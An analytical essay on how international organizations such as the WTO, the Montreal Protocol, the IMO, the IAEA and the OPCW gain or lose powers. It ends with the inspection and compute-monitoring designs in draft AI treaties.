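The states that founded the WTO in 1995 gave it a body much like an appeal court. A panel heard each trade dispute first, and either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms that could be renewed once. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs against it. The negotiators knew they were creating a powerful body, and wrote into the rules that its rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the WTO's agreements.

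The United States came to believe that the Appellate Body ignored this limit. Its greatest grievance concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating the amount of dumping, which means selling goods abroad below their normal price. Suppose a machine costs $100 in its home market, and the maker sells one in the United States for $90 and another for $110. The average American price is $100, so overall there is no dumping. American officials would count $10 of dumping on the first sale and zero, instead of minus $10, on the second. They would therefore find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and could impose a duty of 5 per cent.

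The WTO's agreement on dumping does not mention zeroing. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled against the European Union's use of it, and in later years against several American versions. It reasoned that officials must measure dumping for the product as a whole and compare prices fairly. The United States replied that negotiators had never agreed to ban zeroing, and that the agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits more than one. On this view, the judges had given other countries a concession that those countries had failed to win in negotiations.

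American officials had other complaints. The judges often missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, although the rules say proceedings may "in no case" exceed it. They commented on legal questions they did not need to decide. They also expected panels to follow their earlier rulings unless there were "cogent reasons" not to, even though the treaty does not make those rulings precedents.

The judges' defenders answered that a tribunal cannot refuse to decide a case because the text is vague, and that governments had often left it vague because they could not agree. The rules also describe the system as providing "security and predictability", which would be hard to provide if similar cases were decided differently. The United States had itself won most of the cases it brought. If members thought a ruling was wrong, the WTO's founding treaty let them adopt an authoritative interpretation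 by a three-quarters majority.

The complaint about the deadline was well founded, because the text is clear. Zeroing is harder to judge. The judges' reading of "fair comparison" was reasonable, but the agreement also required them to allow other reasonable readings. Members' power to override the judges was mainly theoretical. They have never used it, and the United States could not have persuaded three quarters of them to defend a practice that many wanted to stop.

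But it could veto appointments, because members choose the judges by consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing rulings in which he had taken part. Thirteen former members of the Appellate Body warned in a letter that tying reappointment to particular decisions would endanger the judges' independence. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended. An appeal needs three judges, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new cases. The last judge left a year later.

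Other members had tried to meet the American objections. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, proposed a decision restating that the judges must keep to the deadline, must not review facts and do not create binding precedents. The United States rejected it, saying that the rules already contained these limits and that nobody had explained why the judges had felt free to disregard them. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. A group of more than two thirds of the members has formally proposed more than ninety times that new appointments begin, and the United States has refused each time.

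The loss of the Appellate Body also weakened the panels below it. A losing government can still appeal, and the panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending. Because there is nobody to hear the appeal, it stays pending indefinitely. The United States appealed in this way in January 2023, after panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs it had introduced in 2018. India and Indonesia have done the same. An objection to how judges used their powers has therefore left every member free to reject panel rulings it dislikes.

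The drafters could have prevented this tactic by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrived, or by letting a large majority appoint them. The same clauses would protect a tribunal under an AI treaty from a single hostile member. That member could still disobey the tribunal, though, and a government that could no longer block the tribunal's work might leave the treaty instead.

In April 2020, the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration, so its founders did not need American consent. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal and aim to decide within 90 days. The first ruling came in December 2022, when Colombia largely lost a dispute with the EU over duties on frozen fries. In July 2025, arbitrators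 ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

Japan joined the arrangement in 2023 and Britain in 2025, bringing it to 57 WTO members, counting each EU state. In 2026 the Appellate Body still had no judges, and the United States and India remained outside the arrangement that substitutes for it. Most of the states that accept the arbitrators' authority had been content with the authority of the Appellate Body's judges.

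## The ozone treaty: growth agreed in advance

The WTO's founders told its judges not to add to members' obligations, and the members later disputed whether the judges had done so. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 expected to need stricter obligations later and agreed in advance how a majority could impose them. The protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones at the time were CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Scientists could not yet say how much damage these chemicals were doing, so the first version only froze the use of halons and required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

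The treaty also contained an *adjustment clause*, which lets the members change existing limits by vote without new ratification. Because the treaty itself grants this power, a state that dislikes a stricter limit can hardly call it ultra vires (beyond the members' legal powers) if the members followed the procedure and the treaty already listed the chemical.

### From proposal to binding rule

The UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, which gives the original text, sets out the procedure in paragraph 9. A government that wants a faster cut sends a proposal to the secretariat, which must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. Any change must be based on the scientific and technical assessments that expert panels carry out at least every four years. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt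 the change. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, then notifies every party, and the new limit normally takes effect six months later. It binds all parties, including any that voted against it or missed the meeting. A state that cannot accept the limit can only leave the protocol, on a year's notice.

In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Rich countries used most of them, so a few large consumers could have blocked any change. The parties replaced this test at a meeting in London in 1990. The amendment in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) requires the two thirds to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

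Suppose that 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote on a proposal, which needs a two-thirds majority, or 100 votes. If every developing country and 20 developed countries support it, it gets 130 votes but still fails, because 20 is not a majority of the 40 developed countries. The new rule was a concession to developing countries, which had little weight when votes depended on consumption. They now make up about three quarters of the parties, so a two-thirds majority is hard to reach without most of them even without the rule, which now mainly protects developed countries.

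The parties also adopted an adjustment at the London meeting, and comparing it with the amendment shows how much time an adjustment saves. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which put further chemicals under control, bound only the states that ratified it. By September 1999, 136 of the protocol's 170 parties had done so, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). She also notes that the protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and that adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

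The parties appear to have adopted all their adjustments by consensus, without ever using the vote. The voting rule can still influence the result. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, Bélanger and Morin (2023) observe that governments negotiate a consensus while working out how a vote would probably go. A government that expects to lose a vote has reason to ask for concessions and then give way. But the ozone treaty does not show whether a powerful state would obey an adjustment it had openly voted against.

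### The bargain of 2007

Industry replaced many uses of CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, but less. The parties amended the treaty in 1992 to control HCFCs. As of 2007, developed countries had to stop using them by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. Six governments or groups of governments, including the United States, Mauritius, and Argentina with Brazil, proposed a faster phase-out.

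On 21 September 2007 the parties brought both phase-out dates forward by ten years. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* required developed countries to cut their HCFCs by 75 per cent by 2010, 90 per cent by 2015 and completely by 2020, apart from 0.5 per cent for servicing old equipment until 2030. Developing countries measure their cuts from their average for 2009 and 2010. A country that averaged 1,000 tons could use 1,000 tons in 2013, 900 in 2015, 650 in 2020 and 325 in 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it may use an average of 25 tons a year for servicing.

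China produced more HCFCs than any other country and had led the opposition. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) says China became more flexible in return for commitments on money and access to alternatives. The decision promised "stable and sufficient" support from the treaty's fund for developing countries. It also told the fund's managers to revise the rule that denied factories built after 1995 money to close or convert. The other parties could legally have outvoted China, but they needed it to close or convert its factories, so they paid for its agreement.

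Russia got much less. It counts as a developed country under the protocol and cannot draw on the fund. Its delegate said Russia would find the faster schedule difficult but did not try to stop it. He may have seen no point in opposing a proposal that could pass without Russia's support, though he also spoke of wanting a compromise.

Governments that accept an early end date can also ask for exemptions. Developed countries had to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide used on soil and stored crops, by 2005, except for "critical" uses that the parties approve. The parties disagreed so seriously over these exemptions that they held two extraordinary meetings, in 2004 and 2005. At the 2007 meeting they approved about 4,400 tonnes for 2009, of which the United States could have up to 3,962, minus its existing stocks. That limit was a fifth less than it had asked for. The exemptions made the deadline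 easier for American farmers, and the parties reduced them year by year.

Adjustments can relax a rule as well as tighten it. According to UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, the parties changed the HCFC rules again in 2018, after experts reported that laboratories would still need these chemicals after 2020.

### Why HFCs needed an amendment

The parties can adjust the limits only for chemicals that the treaty already lists. The 1987 text came close to letting them add new ones by vote as well. Paragraph 10 of Article 2 referred to the ordinary amendment procedure for adding a chemical, but it also said that such a decision would take effect once two thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. In London the parties deleted the sentence about the vote, which ruled out adding chemicals by majority vote. At the same meeting, they agreed to much faster cuts in the listed chemicals.

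This distinction mattered for HFCs, which replaced both CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on them in 2009. India, China and several Gulf states objected for years that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to deal with global warming, which had its own convention. In effect, they were invoking the principle of speciality. Supporters answered that the protocol had helped to create the problem, because companies had adopted HFCs to replace the chemicals it was phasing out.

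In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades. The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019. Unlike an amendment to the IAEA Statute, it binds only the states that ratify it. China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The speciality objection no longer applied to these states, because each had consented to the regulation of HFCs.

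The Kigali Amendment had 169 parties in November 2025, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), in which the protocol's members could only urge the rest to join. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that Madagascar became the 174th party on 10 August 2026. The amendment took effect there on 8 November. About two dozen of the protocol's 198 parties have still not joined, ten years after the amendment was agreed.

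When states ratify rules on a new subject under the ozone treaty, they also accept that a majority can later tighten those rules without another ratification. The Kigali Amendment added HFCs to the list of controlled substances, and the text published by the UK Government (2024) lets the parties adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. The members of an AI agency could use a similar clause to lower a compute threshold, but it would not let them inspect undeclared data centres.

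### Silence as consent in ship safety

Governments that want quick changes but will not accept being outvoted can use another method, called tacit acceptance. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses it for the technical parts of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), such as rules on lifeboats and fire protection. IMO's *Conventions* explains that changes to older shipping treaties took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted them. Many governments never acted on them, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 version of SOLAS received enough acceptances to take effect.

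The 1974 version shifted the burden to objectors. Once two thirds of the governments present and voting in the IMO's safety committee adopt a change, it counts as accepted on a set date, normally one or two years later. The change fails if, before then, more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets amount to at least half of the world's tonnage. A smaller group of objectors cannot stop the change, but it does not bind them while they maintain their objections. Most changes now take effect within 18 to 24 months, and governments had amended the convention 58 times by 2021, according to Bélanger and Morin.

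Under tacit acceptance, a government is bound unless it objects in time, much as under the World Health Organization's health regulations. This works well when delay comes mainly from slow parliaments and busy ministries. It would do little about a state determined to refuse, whereas an ozone adjustment would bind that state. SOLAS also does not allow the faster method for changes to the treaty's basic rules. According to the text on i-law, a legal database, two thirds of the parties must still expressly accept changes to the convention's articles and its chapter of general provisions.

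### Why governments accepted majority rule

DeSombre shows that industry still lacked substitutes for CFCs when the ozone protocol was negotiated, although many people assume that existing substitutes made the negotiators' task easy. DuPont, a major American CFC manufacturer, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. An industry group said that year that fully satisfactory alternatives would not appear in the foreseeable future. Yet in 1988, a year after the protocol, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

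Substitutes therefore better explain why governments tolerated faster cuts in the 1990s than why they agreed to majority rule in 1987. The big consumers could still block an adjustment then, the clause covered only a short list of chemicals, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply. American companies also expected strict laws at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

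The treaty helped bring about substitutes for CFCs, because companies knew that customers around the world would soon have to buy them. Some substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and American taxes on CFCs narrowed the gap. But the treaty also had two advantages that came from its subject. Chemists were able to find replacements, which no treaty can guarantee, and firms such as DuPont could profit from selling them.

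Before 1990, most large developing countries stayed out of the treaty, and by one estimate, India and China alone would be using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of compliance for developing countries, and China and India then joined. The committee that runs the fund has equal numbers of seats for developing and developed countries. A developing country can also notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived. The other parties must then consider its case and cannot start the treaty's violation procedure against it in the meantime. This protected poorer countries from a majority that might vote for cuts and then fail to pay for them.

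The fund's committee also gained influence that no adjustment had given it. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The treaty's wording allowed this, but the committee began to require proof that a country's total use would fall before the fund paid for such a conversion. The committee had no power to command governments, but it could set this condition because they wanted the grants.

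The drafters also chose to include assessment panels, which gave every proposal a common factual basis, so a government could accept a faster cut without relying on a rival's scientists. Experts from industry sat on the technology panel, and some oil and gas representatives who had studied replacements for halons went on to change how their own companies fought fires. Scientists could also measure whether concentrations of the chemicals in the atmosphere were falling, while experts in some other subjects have nothing so easy to measure.

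The treaty also restricted trade with states that stayed out. Its parties had to ban imports of the listed CFCs and halons from outsiders from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Under the London amendment, a state that refused the limits on a newly added substance counted as an outsider for trade in that substance. A country without its own factories had little choice but to join. Trade limits alone did not bring in China and India, which could make their own CFCs and might have supplied other countries outside the treaty. The limits were also hard to enforce. In the 1990s, the CFCs smuggled into some American ports were worth more in total than any other contraband except illegal drugs.

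Few governments have accepted similar rules elsewhere. Bélanger and Morin examined 491 amendment procedures in environmental treaties and found only 30, about 6 per cent, that let a majority make a change which every member had to accept or leave the treaty. Only 16 of these could bind a state that neither agreed nor withdrew, mostly on minor matters. The treaties that the United States and Russia have joined are more likely than others to require every party's consent to an amendment. This may be partly because the two countries belong to many small agreements, where unanimity is easier to reach. But Bélanger and Morin also suggest that powerful states have more to lose from a treaty that others can change without them.

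## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The ozone treaty's members agreed at the start that a majority could tighten its limits. In most of the other cases, members disagreed about whether the founding treaty allowed the new power. The table compares thirteen powers, including the ozone treaty's extension to HFCs, which needed an amendment.

| Power | Trigger | Route | Decision rule | Main objectors | What they could do | Did it last? |
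|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN: peacekeeping at all members' expense | Suez and Congo crises | Votes, then a court opinion | Two thirds of the Assembly; Security Council for the Congo | Soviet Union, France | Refuse to pay | Forces yes; compulsory payment only for operations the permanent members allow |
| Security Council: laws for all states | Attacks of September 2001 | Council's reading of the Charter | Nine of 15 votes, no veto | Pakistan, India | Bargain over the text; comply weakly | Yes |
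| Security Council: sanctions on named people without a hearing | Al-Qaeda attacks | Council's reading of the Charter | Committee consensus | Kadi, EU courts | Stop enforcement in the EU | Yes, with an Ombudsperson for one list |
| WHO: asking whether using nuclear weapons is lawful | Campaign by non-nuclear states | Vote | Simple majority | Nuclear powers | Argue before the Court | No |
| WHO: travel warnings | SARS | Staff practice, then new regulations | Director-general alone | Canada, over the data | Protest; later, reject the regulations | Yes, as non-binding advice |
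| IAEA: environmental sampling, early notice of new plants | Iraq's hidden programme | Interpretation by staff and board | Simple majority of the board | Iran, over early notice | Keep to the old terms | Yes, though Iran rejects early notice |
| IAEA: planning inspections country by country | None | Staff practice | Secretariat alone | Russia, some developing countries | Demand written limits | Yes, within those limits |
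| OPCW: naming users of chemical weapons | Attacks in Syria, Russian vetoes | Vote | Two thirds of those voting | Russia, China, India, Iran, Syria | Refuse entry; oppose the budget | Yes |
| EU: making treaties where it has common rules | Dispute over a road transport agreement | Court judgment | Judges | The Council | Amend the treaty unanimously | Yes, later written into the treaty |
| European Central Bank: large bond purchases | Very low inflation | Bank's reading of its mandate | Governing council | Germany's Constitutional Court | Order the Bundesbank to stop | Yes, with fuller reasons |
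| ILO: a right to strike | None | Experts' reading, then a court opinion | Independent experts | Employers, some governments | Obstruct the follow-up committee | Yes |
| WTO: rulings on points the text left open | Trade disputes | Judges' reading | Binding unless every member objects | United States | Block appointments | No, since 2019 |
| Ozone treaty: limits on HFCs | Climate damage from substitutes | Amendment | Ratification by each state | India, China, Gulf states | Stay out | Yes, for states that ratify |

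Eleven of the thirteen powers have survived in some form. Six arose from a war, an attack or an epidemic, but organizations can also gain powers without a crisis, as when the ILO's experts built up the right to strike over decades. The size of the majority did little to determine whether a power survived. Nearly two thirds of the votes cast in the WHO supported asking the International Court of Justice about nuclear weapons, but the Court refused to answer. The WHO's travel warnings survived although nobody had voted on them beforehand.

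The objectors' means of resistance explain more. The United States could block the appointment of WTO judges, the EU's courts could unfreeze Kadi's money, and France and the Soviet Union could withhold their contributions to peacekeeping. Canada had no similar way to stop the WHO, which only had to publish its warning, and Russia had little leverage over the OPCW, whose investigators could work without its help. A court can stop even an organization that needs nothing from its opponents, but few of these disputes reach court.

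### Four explanations

Delegation theory is one of several explanations political scientists have given for the growth of international organizations. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, treats the member states as a principal and the organization as their agent. It defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority" (quoted in Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, *Discovering cooperation*, 2022), meaning that the members can take the authority back. Members delegate because they want expertise, credible commitments or someone to settle disputes, and an agent can provide these only with some discretion. The agent may then use that discretion in ways the members do not want, which delegation theorists call slack. Members limit slack through detailed rules, reporting duties, budgets and the choice of staff.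 This is harder when they disagree among themselves, because they cannot then agree on a correction.

The SARS warnings fit the theory well, because the WHO's staff acted while the members were still revising the regulations. The American tactics at the WTO also fit it, since control over appointments is a standard way to discipline an agent.

Principal-agent theory has the most trouble explaining the Security Council's counterterrorism laws, because governments, not staff, took the power. Fifteen of them, led by the strongest members of the UN, legislated for the rest. Even if the Council is considered an agent of the whole membership, five of its members can veto any formal attempt to discipline it. The theory also fits the OPCW vote poorly. It treats the members as one collective principal that acts through its voting rule, which would make the vote simply a new grant of authority, but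 Russia's complaint was that the majority had no right to make that grant.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore focus on the staff of international organizations. They argue that an international bureaucracy has authority beyond what states delegate, because people defer to its expertise, its impersonal procedures and its claim to serve shared values. Officials use this authority to define problems, and when they decide what counts as a health emergency or a violation of trade union rights, they usually also create more work for themselves. Barnett and Finnemore therefore expect such organizations to expand, often in directions that no state requested. The ILO's experts fit this account almost perfectly.

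The IAEA's secretariat in 1995 is the hardest case for Barnett and Finnemore to explain, because the experts who stood to gain from a broad reading of the safeguards agreements advised against it. But they also argue that bureaucrats follow their own rules even when this defeats the organization's purpose. They explain the UN Secretariat's failure to press for intervention in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 partly by its attachment to neutrality and consent. This answer is plausible, but it means that the same theory can explain both growth and restraint, and one can't predict which will happen without first knowing the agency's internal culture.

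Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, look instead at the founding treaty. They distinguish open-ended contracts, which state a general ambition such as the EU's "ever closer union", from contracts that specify a particular problem. They claim that organizations with open-ended contracts keep taking on new policy fields, while those with specific contracts mostly keep to their original task. They classified 76 organizations by the language of their founding documents and counted how many of 25 policy fields each worked in. Between their founding and 2010, the open-ended organizations added 6.2 fields on average, while the task-specific organizations added about one.

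The two groups also have very different members. States sign open-ended contracts mainly with countries whose religion, culture or political traditions they share, because they need to trust each other's reading of a vague promise. The median organization with an open-ended contract has ten members, while the median task-specific one has 110. To attract worldwide membership, an organization therefore usually has to define its purpose fairly precisely.

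In a later study of 41 regional organizations, Lenz and colleagues found support for the idea that members delegate more as an organization takes on more fields, because they need independent staff, courts and other bodies to manage the work. They also found that public controversy slows this process in organizations whose members are mostly democracies. They measured controversy by how often newspapers mentioned protesters or demonstrators together with the organization's name. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* reports that when the EU delegated more authority to its own institutions, only regional organizations with open-ended contracts did the same.

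The OPCW fits this theory badly. Its treaty is about as specific as such texts get and its members have little else in common, yet it gained the power to name attackers, which some members bitterly opposed. This does not refute Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, because they count policy fields, and naming attackers belongs to the same field as inspecting stockpiles. But it makes the theory less useful for inspectorates, which tend to gain powers within one field. A worldwide AI agency with a specific treaty would probably not expand into labour or trade policy, but the theory does not address whether its inspectors would gain access to more data centres.

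### Why some emergency powers become permanent

The fourth explanation concerns crises. Kreuder-Sonnen's *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) distinguishes the sudden "authority leaps" that organizations make in emergencies from the slow expansion that other theories describe. The E-International Relations essay *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* explains his view that some of these powers become permanent, which he calls a ratchet, while opponents contain others, which he calls a rollback. The outcome depends on whether supporters convince other governments and the public that the power is proportionate, or opponents convince them that it is not. Supporters do better while people still feel the crisis and can see that the measures work, and opponents do better when the measures intrude on rights that nearly everyone recognizes.

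The United States and most other permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep both the general laws and the sanctions lists, so their power cannot explain why the Council kept the laws largely unchanged but had to reform the lists. The laws restricted only the freedom of states, and in 2004 governments still feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. The lists denied individuals a hearing, and the main fight over them ran from 2006 to 2012, when the sense of crisis had faded.

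Even here, the EU's judges had both a convincing argument and the power to free Kadi's assets in all the member states. People on the Council's other sanctions lists could make much the same complaint but got no Ombudsperson. The theory also does a poor job of explaining the attempt to collect the peacekeeping debts in 1964 and 1965. The forces had answered real emergencies and the measure cost the objectors only money, yet the United States gave way because other governments feared a Soviet walkout. Kreuder-Sonnen is probably right that arguments about proportionality influence governments with no strong stake in a dispute, but those arguments matter less to a state that can halt the organization's work.

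### What two databases show

Case studies cannot establish how common growth is, so political scientists have also scored organizations' written rules. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) describes the Measure of International Authority, which gives each organization two annual scores between 0 and 1. The delegation score measures the role of independent bodies, such as secretariats and courts, in setting the agenda, taking final decisions and settling disputes. The pooling score measures how far member states give up their individual vetoes when they decide together. Both scores are averages over six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the treaty, setting the budget, dealing with unpaid contributions and making policy.

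Suppose a plenary can adopt a rule by a two-thirds majority, but the rule is only conditionally binding and applies only to states that ratify it. For pooling, a two-thirds vote scores 0.66. The researchers multiply this by 0.75 because the rule is conditionally binding and by 0.5 because states must ratify it, which leaves about 0.25. A simple majority vote that bound every state at once would score 1.

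In the 51 organizations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, mostly after 1992. Of all 76 organizations scored from 1950 onwards, 44 gained delegation and five lost some. Pooling rose in 37, fell in 12 and did not change in 27. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues also found that organizations with high pooling mostly had it from the beginning. The IAEA is one of these, and simple-majority voting on its board comes from its Statute.

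Lenz and colleagues extended the series to 2019 for their 41 regional organizations. In the 20 that existed from 1975 onwards, average delegation increased from 0.14 to 0.29, though growth slowed in the 2010s. Delegation declined in only 22 of 1,888 year-to-year comparisons. The dataset's web page, *International authority* by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, shows that the full collection also runs to 2019 and includes the UN, the WHO, the IAEA, the ILO, the WTO and the EU, but not the OPCW.

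*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) instead measures the authority that organizations exercise over states. It covers a sample of 34 organizations, drawn from 174 active in 2012 and balanced by region and subject, and codes more than a thousand legal documents for the years from 1920 to 2013. Each of seven functions, from setting the agenda to enforcing rules, gets one score for autonomy, meaning how far the organization can act without every member's agreement, and another for how tightly the result binds states. The combined score is the square root of their product, so a zero on either makes it zero. An ordinary average would give 0.5 to a fully independent panel whose decisions bound nobody.

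On this measure, the average organization scored 0.27 in 2010, the UN 0.62 and the EU 0.70. Authority had grown over time, but Zürn and colleagues conclude that it is more limited than much of the literature suggests. The results depend heavily on the measure. Among the 33 organizations that both databases cover, the UN ranks second in Zürn and colleagues' database and nineteenth for delegation in the other, partly because only the first includes the UN's power to sanction states that break its rules.

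Both teams score written rules, for good reasons. Other researchers can check a treaty clause, and Zürn and colleagues argue that informal practices bind states less when their interests conflict. But the databases are therefore a poor record of unwritten powers. The WHO's new authority of 2003 could appear in them only after members had put it in the regulations, and peacekeeping, which the Charter still does not mention, is hard to capture at all. The databases can also overstate an organization's power in practice, because a coder would have to give a high score to the OPCW's challenge inspection, which no state is known to have requested. The rising averages are good evidence that states wrote more authority into their agreements after the Cold War, but they show little about how often organizations went beyond those agreements.

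### Do members leave when organizations grow?

If an organization's growing powers drove members away, their departure might limit that growth. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations, with no upward trend. About half of the states that left later returned, and governments carried out only about one in ten threats to leave. States often withdraw as a last attempt to bargain for change, and are most likely to do so when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or their power is declining.

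Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organization's authority and withdrawals from it. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites one study that found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority and another that found no relationship. The American exit from the WHO does not settle the question because it had several causes.

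The 2024 article examined 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 to see whether member withdrawals made them more likely to die. An organization counted as dead if it dissolved its headquarters, fell below three members or held no plenary meeting for ten years. The average withdrawal did not raise the risk of death, and even several withdrawals had no strong effect, but the departure of a founding member did raise the risk. When an economically powerful member left, the organization was, if anything, more likely to survive, perhaps because the shock led to reforms or united the remaining members.

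However, the article reports Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that more than a third of all international organizations ever created have ceased to exist, and Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra's finding that large secretariats make this less likely. Julia Gray has shown that many others survive as "zombies", which continue to operate after they have stopped delivering much to their members. The WTO fits neither category, because it lost its appeal judges but kept its members and the rest of its work. A state that dislikes one of an organization's powers can often disable that power without leaving the organization.

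### The powers nobody claimed

Eleven of the thirteen powers survived, but that would be a misleading success rate because lawyers and historians write about powers that somebody claimed. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that organizations meet 100 tasks their treaties do not mention. In 90 of them, the staff do nothing or ask the members for an amendment. In the other ten, they claim the power, and eight of the claims last. Anyone who studied only those ten disputes would conclude that organizations usually succeed, although they gained an unwritten power in only eight of the 100 cases.

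The quantitative research has related problems. Zürn and colleagues sampled only organizations that were still active in 2012, which leaves out those that had already shut down. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory rests on six cases, and in each one an organization had already taken an emergency power. More broadly, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks describe the international order since 1945 in their introduction as a single case, sustained partly by American dominance and the absence of a world war. Trends from that period may not continue under other conditions.

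The IAEA's reforms after the Gulf War show which powers an organization considered but did not claim, which is rarely visible. The agency left most of the new access to a protocol that each state could refuse, even though Iraq had just given it the strongest argument it had ever had for more power. This is only one agency, but its record suggests that organizations act first and look for authority later less often than the famous disputes make it seem.

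### Four kinds of power

The cases also differ in whether the new power let an organization gather information, set standards, judge a state's compliance, or compel a state to act. Staff have most often extended their powers without new consent when gathering information. The WHO began to use unofficial reports of disease, and the IAEA began to use environmental samples, satellite images and a new way of deciding where to inspect. Doctors, laboratories and other governments can supply such information, so the state concerned has trouble blocking it.

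Zürn and colleagues' figures seem to contradict this. Monitoring averages only 0.14, below enforcement at 0.17, and both have grown little. But their database gives monitoring a high score only when it is intrusive, such as on-site inspection, and their sample includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW. In the cases, information-gathering grew mainly outside the inspected state's borders or at places already open to inspectors. Entry to new places nearly always required the state's consent.

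Powers to judge compliance have grown almost as readily. In the database, rule interpretation averages 0.37, second only to agenda-setting at 0.45, and both have grown substantially. An organization that has to apply a vague text must decide what it means, as the ILO's experts and the WTO's judges did. But an adverse finding singles out one state or group and gives it a strong reason to fight back, as the United States did at the WTO and the employers did at the ILO.

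Standard-setting scores 0.32 and has also grown considerably, but in these cases it grew mostly under clauses members had accepted beforehand, as in the ozone and shipping treaties. The Security Council's counterterrorism laws are the main exception, though the Council already had an express power to bind every state.

Powers to compel states have grown least. The UN failed to collect the peacekeeping debts, and the IAEA failed to get into North Korea's suspect buildings. The OPCW came closest to an exception when its investigators' findings led to the suspension of Syria's voting rights, but the treaty already provided for that penalty.

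## Inspections and compute monitoring under draft AI treaties

The organizations in the earlier cases mostly stretched treaties whose drafters had not foreseen the problem. People drafting an AI treaty today can foresee some of the problems, and two recent drafts would therefore let the agency rewrite many of its own rules. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reworks that text into an agreement led by the United States and China.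 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a milder International AI Agency, which would promote AI as well as supervise it.

MIRI presents its draft as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The drafts are still useful because they show which powers careful drafters would write into a treaty and which they would leave to the agency.

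### Three designs

Like the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Superintelligence Agency has a conference of all members, a council and a secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats on the 15-member council, but nobody has a veto, and most decisions take a simple majority. Ten council members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the training limit for every member of the agency.

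MIRI's draft treaty would ban anyone from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A member must report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, hand over the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data. The run may begin if the agency does not reply within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared building under continuous monitoring.

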